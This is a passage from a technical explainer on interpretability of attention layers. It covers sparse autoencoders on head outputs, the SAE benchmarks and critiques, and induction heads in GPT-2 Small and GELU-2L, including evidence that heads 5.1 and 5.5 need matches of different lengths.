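For example, if a layer has three heads and a feature's slices have norms 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the norms add up to 1.5. The first head therefore has an attribution of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, and the other two have 0.2 each. A feature spread evenly over the 12 heads of a GPT-2 Small layer would have an attribution of about 0.08 to each head.

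Head attribution can be used to study what a given head writes. For each of the 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues ranked the layer's features by their attribution to that head and examined the top ten. They note that the measure is only a proxy. With squared norms, the first head in the example would get 0.82 instead of 0.6. The measure also doesn't account for $W_O$, which may amplify one head's slice and shrink another's before they reach the residual stream.

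### What activated it in this sentence?

Head attribution depends only on the SAE's weights, so it is the same for every text. To find out which head activated a feature on a particular token, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution. Before the ReLU, and leaving the bias aside, the activation of feature $k$ is the dot product of its encoder row $w_k$ with $z_{cat}$. Cutting $w_k$ into slices in the same way splits this into one contribution per head:

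$$w_k \cdot z_{cat} = \sum_h w_k^h \cdot z^h$$

Since $z^h$ is the attention-weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij}^h v_j^h$ of the head's value vectors, each contribution splits further by source token:

$$w_k \cdot z_{cat} = \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h \,(w_k^h \cdot v_j^h)$$

This is linear in the value vectors only if the attention weights are constant. When the model runs, a different word at position $j$ would also change the weights, so direct feature attribution fixes them at the values they had on the actual text. The activation before the ReLU is then exactly the sum of the value vectors' contributions.

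Suppose the layer has three heads and a feature stands for "boiled comes next" in the kettle sentence. At the second "kettle", the first head puts 0.8 of its attention on "boiled" and 0.2 on the opening word. If the dot products of the feature's encoder slice for this head with the two words' value vectors are 5 and 0, then "boiled" contributes $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ through this head. If the other two heads contribute 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 4.8, and an encoder bias of −0.8 brings the feature's activation to 4.

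The first head supplies 83% of that total, although its head attribution could be 0.6. Head attribution uses the decoder weights, while direct feature attribution uses the encoder weights and, unlike head attribution, depends on the text. A researcher should check both measures before claiming that a head is responsible for a feature.

For a feature of GELU-2L that is active in texts about pets, the split by source token shows that the leading head draws mostly on earlier words such as "dog" and "canine". The method can show what a head moved and from where, but not why the head attended there, because it takes as given the attention pattern, which depends on the QK circuit.

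Kissane and colleagues also trace a feature's activation back through earlier layers. If the normalisation before each layer is frozen too, the value vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, so the researchers can divide the activation among the attention features of earlier layers, then divide those features' activations in the same way. They call this recursive direct feature attribution. It can't pass through MLP layers, whose activation function is nonlinear, so it omits any influence that runs through an MLP.

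### How well do the dictionaries work?

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 Small, on the second layer of GELU-2L and on layer 6 of Gemma-2B, an open 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They measured sparsity by the average number of active features per token. To measure fidelity, they replaced $z_{cat}$ with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model as usual and compared three values of its prediction loss:

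$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{SAE} - L_{intact}}{L_{zero} - L_{intact}}$$

Here $L_{zero}$ is the loss when zeros replace the layer's output. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | Active per token | Loss recovered | Interpretable features (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 24,576 | 3 | 99% | 97% (82–100) |
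| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 24,576 | 20 | 78% | 87% (69–96) |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 24,576 | 16 | 90% | 97% (83–100) |
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 24,576 | 15 | 84% | 77% (58–90) |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 24,576 | 15 | 88% | 97% (83–100) |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 49,152 | 20 | 85% | 80% (61–92) |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 24,576 | 19 | 82% | 77% (58–90) |
| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 49,152 | 19 | 83% | 70% (51–85) |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 24,576 | 20 | 76% | 60% (41–77) |
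| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 24,576 | 21 | 83% | 77% (58–90) |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 24,576 | 16 | 85% | 80% (61–92) |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 24,576 | 8 | 89% | 63% (44–80) |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% (65–94) |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% (47–83) |

In GPT-2 Small, the SAEs describe a typical attention output with about 20 features or fewer, from dictionaries of at least 24,576 features. The SAEs for layers 5 and 6, which contain the best-known induction heads, do about as well as the others. The Gemma-2B result is weaker, since that SAE uses more than four times as many features per token and still recovers less of the loss. This is only one layer of one larger model, so it is hard to say whether the method works less well at scale or the dictionary was just too small.

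The interpretability percentages come from small samples of about 30 random features per layer. Two of the paper's authors counted a feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern in both the 20 texts that activated it most and a sample of weaker activations. The 95% confidence intervals for single layers are up to 37 percentage points wide. The data support the claim that layer 4 (97%) has more interpretable features than layer 8 (60%), but not that layer 5 (80%) has more than layer 7 (70%). The average of 80% for GPT-2 Small is more precise, with a sampling error of about four points either way, because it uses about 360 features.

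A larger sample wouldn't remove the possible bias of the raters, who knew what they hoped to find. People are also good at seeing patterns in 20 examples. The raters had no control for comparison, such as features from an SAE trained on a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later showed that this control matters when language models do the rating. Human raters may be better at telling the two apart, but a high percentage alone can't show that the features reflect something the model learned.

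The percentages also leave out dead features, which are almost never active. In the first GELU-2L dictionary, 24% of the features were dead and the researchers could interpret 82% of the rest, so about 62% of the whole dictionary was interpretable. Dead features don't harm the analysis of a text, but they waste capacity, so the researchers tried to revive them by resetting their weights during training.

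Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeros may be too harsh a baseline for loss recovered. A harsh baseline makes the SAE look better. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.2, and replacing the layer's output with zeros raises it to 4.0. The SAE then recovers 80% of the loss. If replacing the output with its average raises the loss only to 3.5, the same SAE recovers 60% against that baseline. They chose zeros so that others could compare the results with Anthropic's earlier ones, and they advise researchers to report the raw losses as well.

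Even with a fair baseline, the score would only be an average over ordinary text, so a dictionary could reconstruct common behaviours well and induction poorly without much effect on the score. The SAEs were also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so their training data contained no examples of a head copying something from further back.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

Later SAE suites included attention-output dictionaries for much larger models. Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in August 2024, has them for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but not for Gemma 2 27B. They follow the design of Kissane and colleagues, in which each SAE covers all the heads in a layer and takes their output vectors before $W_O$ is applied. The dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 features for the 2B model and about 16,000 or 131,000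 for the 9B model. Training the entire suite took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

Lieberum and colleagues report the raw increase in loss rather than a percentage of a baseline. The increase is smaller for attention and MLP dictionaries than for those on the residual stream, even though all three leave about the same share of the variance in their inputs unexplained. The researchers suggest that this is because a single attention layer adds only a small part of the residual stream, so a poor reconstruction has little effect on the rest of the model. A small increase in loss is therefore weaker evidence of a good reconstruction for an attention dictionary than for one on the residual stream.

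*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the suite to the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It covers the attention output of every layer with dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 features, again using the joined head outputs before $W_O$. The penalty now pushes each SAE towards a chosen number of active features per token, such as 10 or 100. The suite also includes versions adapted to the chat models.

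A language model has replaced the human raters. It writes an explanation of a feature from examples, then uses the explanation to guess which new texts activate the feature. McDougall and colleagues' scores are for residual-stream features, so they don't establish how interpretable attention features are in these models. Both Gemma Scope papers note that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

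### Do SAEs find the right features?

Between the two releases, DeepMind's interpretability team became much less optimistic about SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which describes an attempt to use SAEs to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared classifiers built on SAE features to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They expected SAE features to help most on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns. So they tested both kinds of classifier on new datasets and on jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training.

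The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A classifier based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features, it fitted the training set and did well on similar data, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions was also significantly worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and lowered the priority of research on improving them.

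*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) tested SAE-based probes in conditions that ought to favour them, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. The SAE probes occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEBench, a benchmark that compares many kinds of SAE, supports the view that simple probes often match or beat SAE features when labelled data are available, and that the clearest advantage of SAEs is finding structure without labels.

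Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment tests the wrong claim. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give a sparse classifier an advantage on unfamiliar data, because there was never a strong reason to think that using few concepts improves generalisation. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one in the labels. A probe trained on the labels would then do better even if the SAE had found exactly the concept the model uses. They suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse.

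A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision also rested on failed attempts at several other tasks and on known flaws in SAEs, such as missing features. He thought the size of the gap was informative too, because it meant that either the SAE had failed to find the concept or the model had no such concept.

Marks seems right that a failed classifier doesn't show that a dictionary is wrong, but this objection is weaker against experiments where the true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial data from known features and trained four current types of SAE on it. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the correct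 features. The loss-recovered figures for GPT-2 Small are therefore limited evidence that its SAE features are correct.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether the SAE is at fault before giving up on sparse features. Linear probes also fail on unfamiliar combinations of concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions, so they aren't a general solution. In the paper's toy example, sparse coding recovers all the concepts by searching for the best combination of features separately for each input, while an SAE fails even with full supervision.

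The three directions in the plane show why this can happen. When the first two concepts were both present with strength 1, the encoder gave each a strength of 0.5. Doubling the encoder weights would correct this, but the encoder would then give a concept that is present alone twice its true strength. A search for the sparsest exact combination with no negative strengths would find the correct strengths in both cases.

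The criticism most relevant to comparing heads is that what counts as one feature can depend on the SAE's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs may learn narrower, combined concepts, rather than just adding concepts that smaller ones missed. The L1 penalty encourages this. When two perpendicular features are both active with strength 1, the penalty is 2, but a single feature for the combination would have strength $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about 1.41. If "red" and "triangle" are often active together, an SAE with room for more features can therefore reduce its penalty by also learning "red triangle".

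The number of features a head writes depends partly on the size of the dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, the dictionary for layer 5 is twice as large as the one for layer 6, so if head 5.1 wrote more induction features than head 6.9, the difference might come from the SAEs rather than the heads. Comparing 5.1 with 5.5 is safer because they share a dictionary.

One of the DeepMind researchers wrote in the same discussion that he now sees SAEs as similar to clustering algorithms, which find useful groupings but not necessarily the true ones, and that SAEs could still help generate hypotheses. Despite its change of priorities, the team released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* it says it hopes others will find the tool useful. Later papers that draw on it include *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

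When Kissane and colleagues used their SAEs to study induction heads, the features attributed to heads 5.1 and 5.5 suggested that the two heads need matches of different lengths. The researchers then tested this by measuring attention patterns without the SAEs, so the criticisms of SAEs apply only to how they arrived at the hypothesis.

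## What do induction heads write, feature by feature?

One feature in the SAE for the two-layer model GELU-2L is active on the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black". Induction predicts "board" there because "board" followed "black" the first time. Kissane and colleagues call the feature "'board' is next by induction" and use it as a case study of what an SAE finds in an induction head's output.

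The researchers guessed the feature's meaning from a few signs listed in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*. The feature was active on repeated tokens, it raised the logit of "board" more than that of any other token, and its decoder weights were relatively large for head 1.6, which scores as an induction head on repeated random tokens. These signs also fit several other explanations, so the researchers tested their guess.

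### When is the "board" feature active?

A simple rule flags a position if the same token occurred earlier with "board" right after it, and also covers some looser matches. Comparing the rule with the feature shows whether the feature is active only at flagged positions (specificity) and whether it is active at all of them (sensitivity).

The feature was highly specific to "board" induction at high activations, but at low activations it was often active where the rule did not apply. Some of these cases were loose forms of "board" induction that the rule had missed. Kissane and colleagues expect others to arise because the dictionary is too small or because the model stores concepts in overlapping directions. They also note that weak activations have less influence on the prediction. When they weighted each case by its activation, "board" induction accounted for most of the total.

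Over a million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the rule was only 0.50, partly because the rule either applies or doesn't, while the feature's activation varies in strength. But if the feature were active exactly where the rule applied, with strengths spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation would be about 0.87. Varying strength is therefore probably not the only cause, and the disagreements at low activations must also lower the correlation.

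The same million tokens contained 68 false negatives, positions where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. The researchers checked them all by hand and judged that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for another token. In one piece of code, "Board" follows "on" in an early line, but "Challenge", "Offer" and other words follow "on" in later lines. An induction head divides its attention among all the earlier matches, so the single "Board" probably gets only a small share. These cases look more like faults in the rule than in the feature. Calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how often the rule applied.

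Kissane and colleagues also ruled out the hypotheses that the feature signals induction in general, whatever the next token, or any prediction of "board", whatever the reason. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, where induction applies throughout the second copy, the feature was active only where "board" was due. It stayed inactive on a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", where "board" is an obvious continuation without any repetition. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the same sentence, it became active. These are only a few handmade inputs, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a feature is always active in some situation.

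### What produces the feature, and what does it do?

Direct feature attribution, which divides a feature's activation among the heads, identifies head 1.6 as the main contributor. Over 10 million tokens, this head accounts for 94% of what the researchers call the variance explained, which is the sum of a head's squared contributions as a share of the total for all heads. Squaring favours the largest contributor. If head 1.6 always contributed 4 and one other head always contributed 1, its share would be 16/17, or 94%, although it supplied only 80% of the unsquared total. Head 1.6 clearly dominates, but the 94% figure is consistent with some contribution from other heads.

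Splitting the feature's activation by source token shows that the head copies information mainly from earlier "board" tokens. These tokens account for most of the variance, and for more than 99.9% of it when the activation is above 5. The attention patterns are consistent with this, since head 1.6 mostly attends to "board" when the feature is active.

To find out what the feature depends on in the first layer, the researchers took one text that activates it and a corrupted version that doesn't, then swapped internal activations between the two runs. The feature depended on the output of head 0.2, a previous-token head. This traces the SAE feature to the standard induction circuit.

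The feature also affects the output as expected. When the researchers removed it from the SAE's reconstruction, 82% of the total increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token. GELU-2L has no further attention layer, so the feature can affect the prediction only directly or through the second layer's MLP. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* blocks these routes one at a time. Blocking the direct route raised the loss more often and by larger amounts, and 84% of that increase came from "board" predictions. For the MLP route the share was 55%, so the MLP may also use the feature for something else, which the researchers did not investigate.

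### How many such features are there?

The researchers then searched the dictionary for other features of the form "this token is next by induction". They first selected every feature whose decoder weights give head 1.6 a head attribution of at least 0.6. Besides the "board" feature, 586 features met this threshold.

This step uses only the SAE's weights, so they also tested how the candidates behave on text. For each candidate, they took the token whose logit it raises most, here called B, and sampled 200 texts containing B. For any token A that comes before B, the feature should be inactive on A the first time the pair AB appears and active on A each later time. The first condition excludes features that encode a fixed association, such as "black" with "board", since these would be active from the start. A candidate passed if it behaved as expected more than 60% of the time.

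Of the 586 candidates, 450 (77%) passed. Only 3 of the 500 control features passed; these controls were chosen because less than 10% of their weight belonged to head 1.6. Replacing the head's output with its average also turned off 443 of the 450. Head attribution is therefore a good guide to induction features in this model, at least when it is high or low. The controls don't cover features with an attribution between 0.1 and 0.6.

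Kissane and colleagues expect both false positives and false negatives. They may have missed induction features that rely on other heads. Head 1.4, for example, has a partial score on the random-token test, and some heads may do induction only on certain tokens. The behavioural test checks A only where B comes next, so a feature that responds to every repeated token could wrongly pass. They had used random text to rule this out for the "board" feature, but the automatic test has no such step. It also doesn't check that the feature's activation comes from an earlier B, a check they planned to add later.

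They estimate that the family makes up about 5% of the live features. That figure matches the 586 candidates, which are 4.7% of the roughly 12,450 live features (the dictionary has 16,384 in total). The 450 candidates that passed the behavioural test make up only 3.6%. Those 450 features may promote fewer than 450 distinct tokens, because two features may promote the same token.

Head 1.6 may also have other functions. The researchers found features that predict punctuation, underscores and variable names in code, and these features almost never passed the induction test. On tokens where the variable-name feature was active, removing head 1.6 raised the average loss from 0.26 to 0.77, whereas removing a control head made almost no difference. They conclude that head 1.6 is polysemantic.

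That conclusion may be right, but the experiment removed the whole head, not just the feature. Variable names often recur in code, so some of the damage could come from losing ordinary induction. A feature that predicts variable names in general would also fail a test based on one particular token, even if the head had found each name by induction.

### Is copying one behaviour or thousands?

GELU-2L has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If every token needed its own induction feature, these features alone would require a dictionary about three times as large as the one Kissane and colleagues trained. Their 450 induction features cover less than 1% of the vocabulary, although they may cover many of the tokens that are repeated most often. When the head copies a token that has no feature, the SAE can only approximate the output by combining features for other tokens. This could explain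 some of the weak activations of the "board" feature where nothing suggests "board".

A larger dictionary would help with the missing tokens, but the SAE would still represent copying very differently from the head. If an induction head puts all its attention on position $j$, it writes

$$h = W_O W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream vector at that position. The same two matrices apply whether the token there is "board" or "boiled". An SAE feature, by contrast, can only write more or less of one fixed direction. To reproduce the same behaviour, the SAE needs a sum such as

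$$\hat{z} = f_{board}\,d_{board} + f_{boiled}\,d_{boiled} + \dots$$

with a separate term for each token and usually just one of them active. (Here $\hat{z}$ is the reconstruction before $W_O$, without the bias.) This amounts to a lookup table.

The table is also much larger than the mechanism it describes. The layer's joined head outputs have 512 entries, so each feature needs 512 encoder weights and 512 decoder weights. With one feature per token, 50,000 tokens require about 51 million weights, compared with about half a million in the value and output matrices of all the layer's heads. This comparison slightly favors the heads, because they receive vectors that already identify the token. With 50,000 tokens and only 512 dimensions, the outputs for different tokens also can't all be independent of one another.

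An SAE would have to split the output into one feature per token even if the head followed a single rule for all tokens, so finding such features is weak evidence that the model treats each token separately. Other methods with the same restriction give similar results. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an induction unit specific to "you" in Pythia-160M in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*.

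*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads, criticises several methods, including attention-output SAEs, for splitting copying into many features when it may be easier to understand as a single behaviour. These methods describe what a head copies using units that each have one output direction (rank 1), but copying needs many output directions and so has a higher rank.

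One example, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, is a head that matches sounds in poetry. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after the rhyming word "dream" and promotes another line break. The match is unusual, but the head still copies what it finds, as in ordinary induction, so a single description of copying would cover both cases.

But high rank alone doesn't prove that a head has only one behaviour. As Luger and colleagues note, a head with many output directions can also use them for unrelated jobs, and head 1.6 may do so with its code features. We need other evidence to show that the per-token features are part of one behaviour.

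In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary note published by Anthropic in April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for such evidence in an 18-layer model. They trained a network with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer. Each feature had one output direction and moved information using its own weighted mix of the attention patterns of the layer's heads. Many induction features had nearly identical mixes and differed only in what they moved, as one would expect if an SAE-like method had split up one broad copying behaviour.

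But the same experiment counts against a sharp division between copying and everything else. If attention behaviours were either very narrow or very broad, grouping the features by their mixes should have produced many small groups and a few large ones. Jermyn and colleagues instead found a smooth range of group sizes, and an SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers together gave a similar result. They suggest that some induction behaviours may copy a wide range of information and others much less. If so, the best description of copying could need more than one unit but far fewer than 50,000.

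Research on MLP layers offers some support for using broader units. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, an Anthropic note from July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that one-direction features split addition into separate facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5. They replaced these features with units that each apply a whole matrix. For the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the new units gave a smaller error at the same number of active units, even when the one-direction features were trained with 1,024 times as much computation. This is partly because each new unit has hundreds of output directions and can do far more than a unit with one. But in a different model, the new units' responses to small changes in the input were also closer to the original layer's, which is better evidence that they capture its computation.

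### What are per-token features still good for?

A broad unit is harder to check than the "board" feature, which led to predictions that a few sentences could refute. Luger and colleagues suspect that another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which helps to select answers to multiple-choice questions, performs one high-rank behaviour. They can't confirm this because they lack a description precise enough to test on new examples. Copying is easier to describe, but "this head copies whatever it attends to" is still a claim about 50,000 tokens, and a head could copy most of them but not the rest.

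Comparing the per-token features of two induction heads in a language model might also show whether they divide the vocabulary between them. Singh and colleagues saw a slight division of labour in what the heads of their toy network copied. A missing feature would by itself be only weak evidence that a head doesn't copy a token, because the dictionary might have been too small to include a feature for it. The researcher would have to run the head on that token and measure the output directly.

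The single rule explains how the head can copy any token. Per-token features are also useful for interpreting a particular prediction, because they show which token the head copied. In the poetry example, Luger and colleagues identify the head's output as copying because a feature for "the current token is a line break" leads to one for "say a line break".

A researcher can learn little about how many functions a head has by counting its per-token features, because two heads could each have hundreds and both be general copiers. A feature's output direction also doesn't depend on which match activated it. The "board" feature writes the same direction whether the preceding token is "black" or "score", and whether the match is one token long or five. If two heads copy the same tokens but need matches of different lengths, the difference will appear in the texts that activate their features,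 not in the tokens those features promote.

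## Do some induction heads need a longer match than others?

In the text "red car stops, blue car turns, blue car", the last word has appeared twice before. A head that matches only the current token finds two candidates for the next word, "stops" and "turns", and has no basis for choosing between them. A head that matches the last two tokens finds "blue car" only once before and can copy "turns". The prefix length is the number of consecutive matching tokens, counted back from the current one. Short-prefix induction works with one matching token, while long-prefix induction needs at least two.

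Longer matches are more reliable but rarer. If the text had ended in "green car", a head that needs a two-token match would have found nothing to copy, while a head that matches "car" alone could still have suggested two plausible verbs. A model could therefore benefit from two heads that copy in the same way but need matches of different lengths.

### What a two-token match requires

In ordinary induction, the query at the last "car" encodes only that word, and the previous-token head marks both "stops" and "turns" as preceded by "car". For the induction head to tell these two positions apart, each key must also encode the word two tokens earlier, which is "red" for "stops" and "blue" for "turns". The query must also encode that "blue" came just before the last "car".

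The head then has to compare the right pairs of tokens. The current token should match the one just before the candidate position, and the previous token should match the one before that. If each agreement adds to the attention score, a candidate at position $j$ gets the score

$$s_{ij} = \beta_1\,[t_i = t_{j-1}] + \beta_2\,[t_{i-1} = t_{j-2}]$$

for a query at position $i$. Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, each bracket equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if not, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each agreement counts. If both are 3, "turns" scores 6 and "stops" scores 3, so after the softmax "turns" gets about 20 times as much attention.

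One way earlier heads could supply the extra token is by working side by side, with one head copying the token one place back and another copying the token two places back. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) found this arrangement in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences.

Two previous-token heads in successive layers can also form a chain. The earlier head writes "preceded by *blue*" at "car". The later head can then copy both "car" and the information about "blue" from "car" to "turns". *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports attention patterns of this kind in an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, and the head in layer 5 appeared to attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the last two tokens.

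A single head can also spread its attention over several recent tokens and write a blend of them. A plain average would lose their order, so "blue car" and "car blue" would look the same, but unequal weights can preserve the order. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a head in a two-layer model does something like this.

All of these routes are still conjecture for head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small, the best-known long-prefix head. Kissane and colleagues identified it as a long-prefix head but did not investigate how the model computes its attention pattern. A chain is at least possible, because they place previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4, before layer 5. The strong connection Wang found from head 4.11 would explain how 5.1 gets one of the two tokens, but not how it gets the other.

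### Heads 5.1 and 5.5

Kissane and colleagues compared the ten SAE features most attributed to each of the two heads. Among those for head 5.1, they noticed "long induction" features, which activated where at least two tokens matched.

Two features that promote a hyphen illustrate the difference. The texts that most strongly activated the feature attributed to head 5.1 all contained long matches, with four matching tokens in the top example. For the feature attributed to head 5.5, most of the texts shared only one token with the earlier occurrence.

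Ten features per head is a small sample, so the researchers treated the difference as a hypothesis and tested it in four ways that didn't use SAEs.

They first varied the length of the match in sequences of random tokens. Head 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with one matching token and higher with longer matches.

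The researchers then found natural passages of the form "A B C … A B", where C is due next, and replaced A with a random token so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. This is probably the best evidence of the four, since it uses real text and changes a single token. Head 5.5 continued to attend to C in the same altered passages, which suggests that head 5.1's attention didn't fall simply because the random token made the text odd.

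Both tests measure attention, which need not affect the prediction, so the researchers also measured direct logit attribution, each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token. The heads differed on this measure too. For 5.1 it rose sharply once two tokens matched, while for 5.5 it stayed roughly constant.

The last test started from where the heads attended rather than from cases of induction. The researchers took a random sample of the training text, kept the positions where a head gave more than 0.3 of its attention to some token other than the first, and checked how long the match was. Head 5.1 responded mostly to long matches and head 5.5 to one-token matches, and this generally held when they changed the threshold.

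The result for 5.5 is weaker evidence than it may seem. One-token matches are probably much more common in ordinary text than longer ones, so a head that treated all matches alike would also attend mostly to one-token matches. The result for 5.1 is more informative, because long matches made up most of its cases even though they are rarer.

None of these tests removed head 5.1 to see whether the model then made worse predictions after long matches. The two heads clearly respond to different things, but it is less clear how much the model depends on the difference.

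### An earlier result from a two-layer model

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Redwood Research had found long-prefix induction a year earlier, but Kissane and colleagues didn't know about that work when they formed their hypothesis. The earlier study used a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, trained on web text. Head 0.0 was a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads.

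The researchers measured how much of the two induction heads' behavior fits the standard account. Their method, path patching, starts from a hypothesis about which routes through the network matter. They feed the real text through those routes and a different, randomly chosen text through all the others. If the hypothesis is complete, the loss on each token stays the same. They report the result as a proportion explained, where 100% means that no loss changes and 0% means that the losses change as much as when every route through the induction heads carries the random text.

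In one version of the hypothesis, the query depended only on the current token and the key only on the token just before the candidate. This version explained 52.5%. Letting both depend on three tokens instead of one raised the figure to 59.5%, and three was the shortest window that worked well. This agrees with Scherlis's earlier result for two-token matching. Head 0.0 attended almost entirely to the previous token, but several other heads, particularly 0.6, attended to several recent tokens. The researchers suggest that a "recent tokens head" like these might supply the longer context.

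The standard account had a larger gap than match length. Head 1.5 also seemed to attend to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, whatever the current token is. When the researchers added the routes needed for this to the full hypothesis, which also covers the value vectors, the proportion explained rose from 55.2% to 73.5%. The longer window had raised the proportion explained by the same hypothesis by only 6.6 percentage points.

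Kissane and colleagues contrast the specialisation they saw in GPT-2 Small with the earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which they describe as finding long-prefix induction in both heads 1.5 and 1.6. But the earlier study's main experiments treat the two heads together, so most of the improvement could come from one of them. The improvement also shows only that older tokens affect what the heads do, not that the heads compare those tokens with earlier ones.

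The two results may not conflict even if both heads use longer matches. A head can respond more strongly to a longer match without needing one. Head 5.5's induction score, for example, rises with prefix length, although one token is enough for a high score. A joint test of 5.1 and 5.5 would probably also favour a longer window. To find out whether the two-layer model has the same division of labour, someone would have to measure attention by prefix length separately for 1.5 and 1.6.

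### How far two heads can take the argument

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are a good pair to compare because they are in the same layer and read the same residual stream, so any difference between them must come from their own weights. One such pair is enough to show that two induction heads in a language model can need matches of different lengths.

Kissane and colleagues' comparison is not enough to show that match length explains why models have several induction heads. They compared only the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, not those in later layers, and studied only one trained network. Training the same architecture again from different initial weights might produce two short-prefix heads, or two heads that fall between short-prefix and long-prefix.

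Larger models have many more heads to explain. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher on a test of prefix matching. That is about 30 of the model's 1,024 heads. Some might need a match of one token, others two and others three, but many would still share the same requirement, so the heads either differ in other ways too or overlap a good deal.

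Evidence from other language models is limited. Kissane and his coworkers ran the random-token test on GPT-2 Medium, a larger model from the same family, and saw signs of both kinds of head. This makes it less likely that the pair in GPT-2 Small is an accident. However, the two models share an architecture, a tokenizer and training data, and the team did not run the other three tests on GPT-2 Medium. A study of all the induction heads in a newer model would be more useful, especially if it showed whether heads fall into two groups or form a continuum.

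### How many heads does a longer match take?

Theorists have studied a more general version of the same mechanism. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, and an n-gram induction head matches the last $n-1$ tokens and copies the token that followed them. Ordinary induction is the case $n = 2$. If the head divides its attention equally among all full matches and attends to nothing else, it predicts token $s$ with probability

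$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\,[t_j = s]}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the $n-1$ tokens before position $j$ are the same as the last $n-1$ tokens of the text, and 0 otherwise. In other words, the head counts what followed the earlier matches.

For the text about cars, $n = 2$ gives "stops" and "turns" a probability of one half each. With $n = 3$, "turns" has a probability of one. The same is true with $n = 4$, because the comma before "blue car" also matches. With $n = 5$ there is no earlier match, so the formula divides zero by zero.

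To study such heads, researchers train small transformers on Markov chains, artificial sequences in which the last $k$ tokens determine the probabilities of the next one. These probabilities are drawn at random for each sequence, so the model can't memorise them and has to estimate them from the sequence itself. A head that matches $k = n-1$ tokens can do this by counting which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens.

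One obvious design uses $k$ heads in the first layer, each of which copies a token from a different distance, and a matching head in the second. But *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that the number of heads doesn't have to grow with the length of the match. A single head can store the last $k$ tokens in one vector if it gives each token three times the weight of the token after it. For a two-token match, the key at "turns" is then

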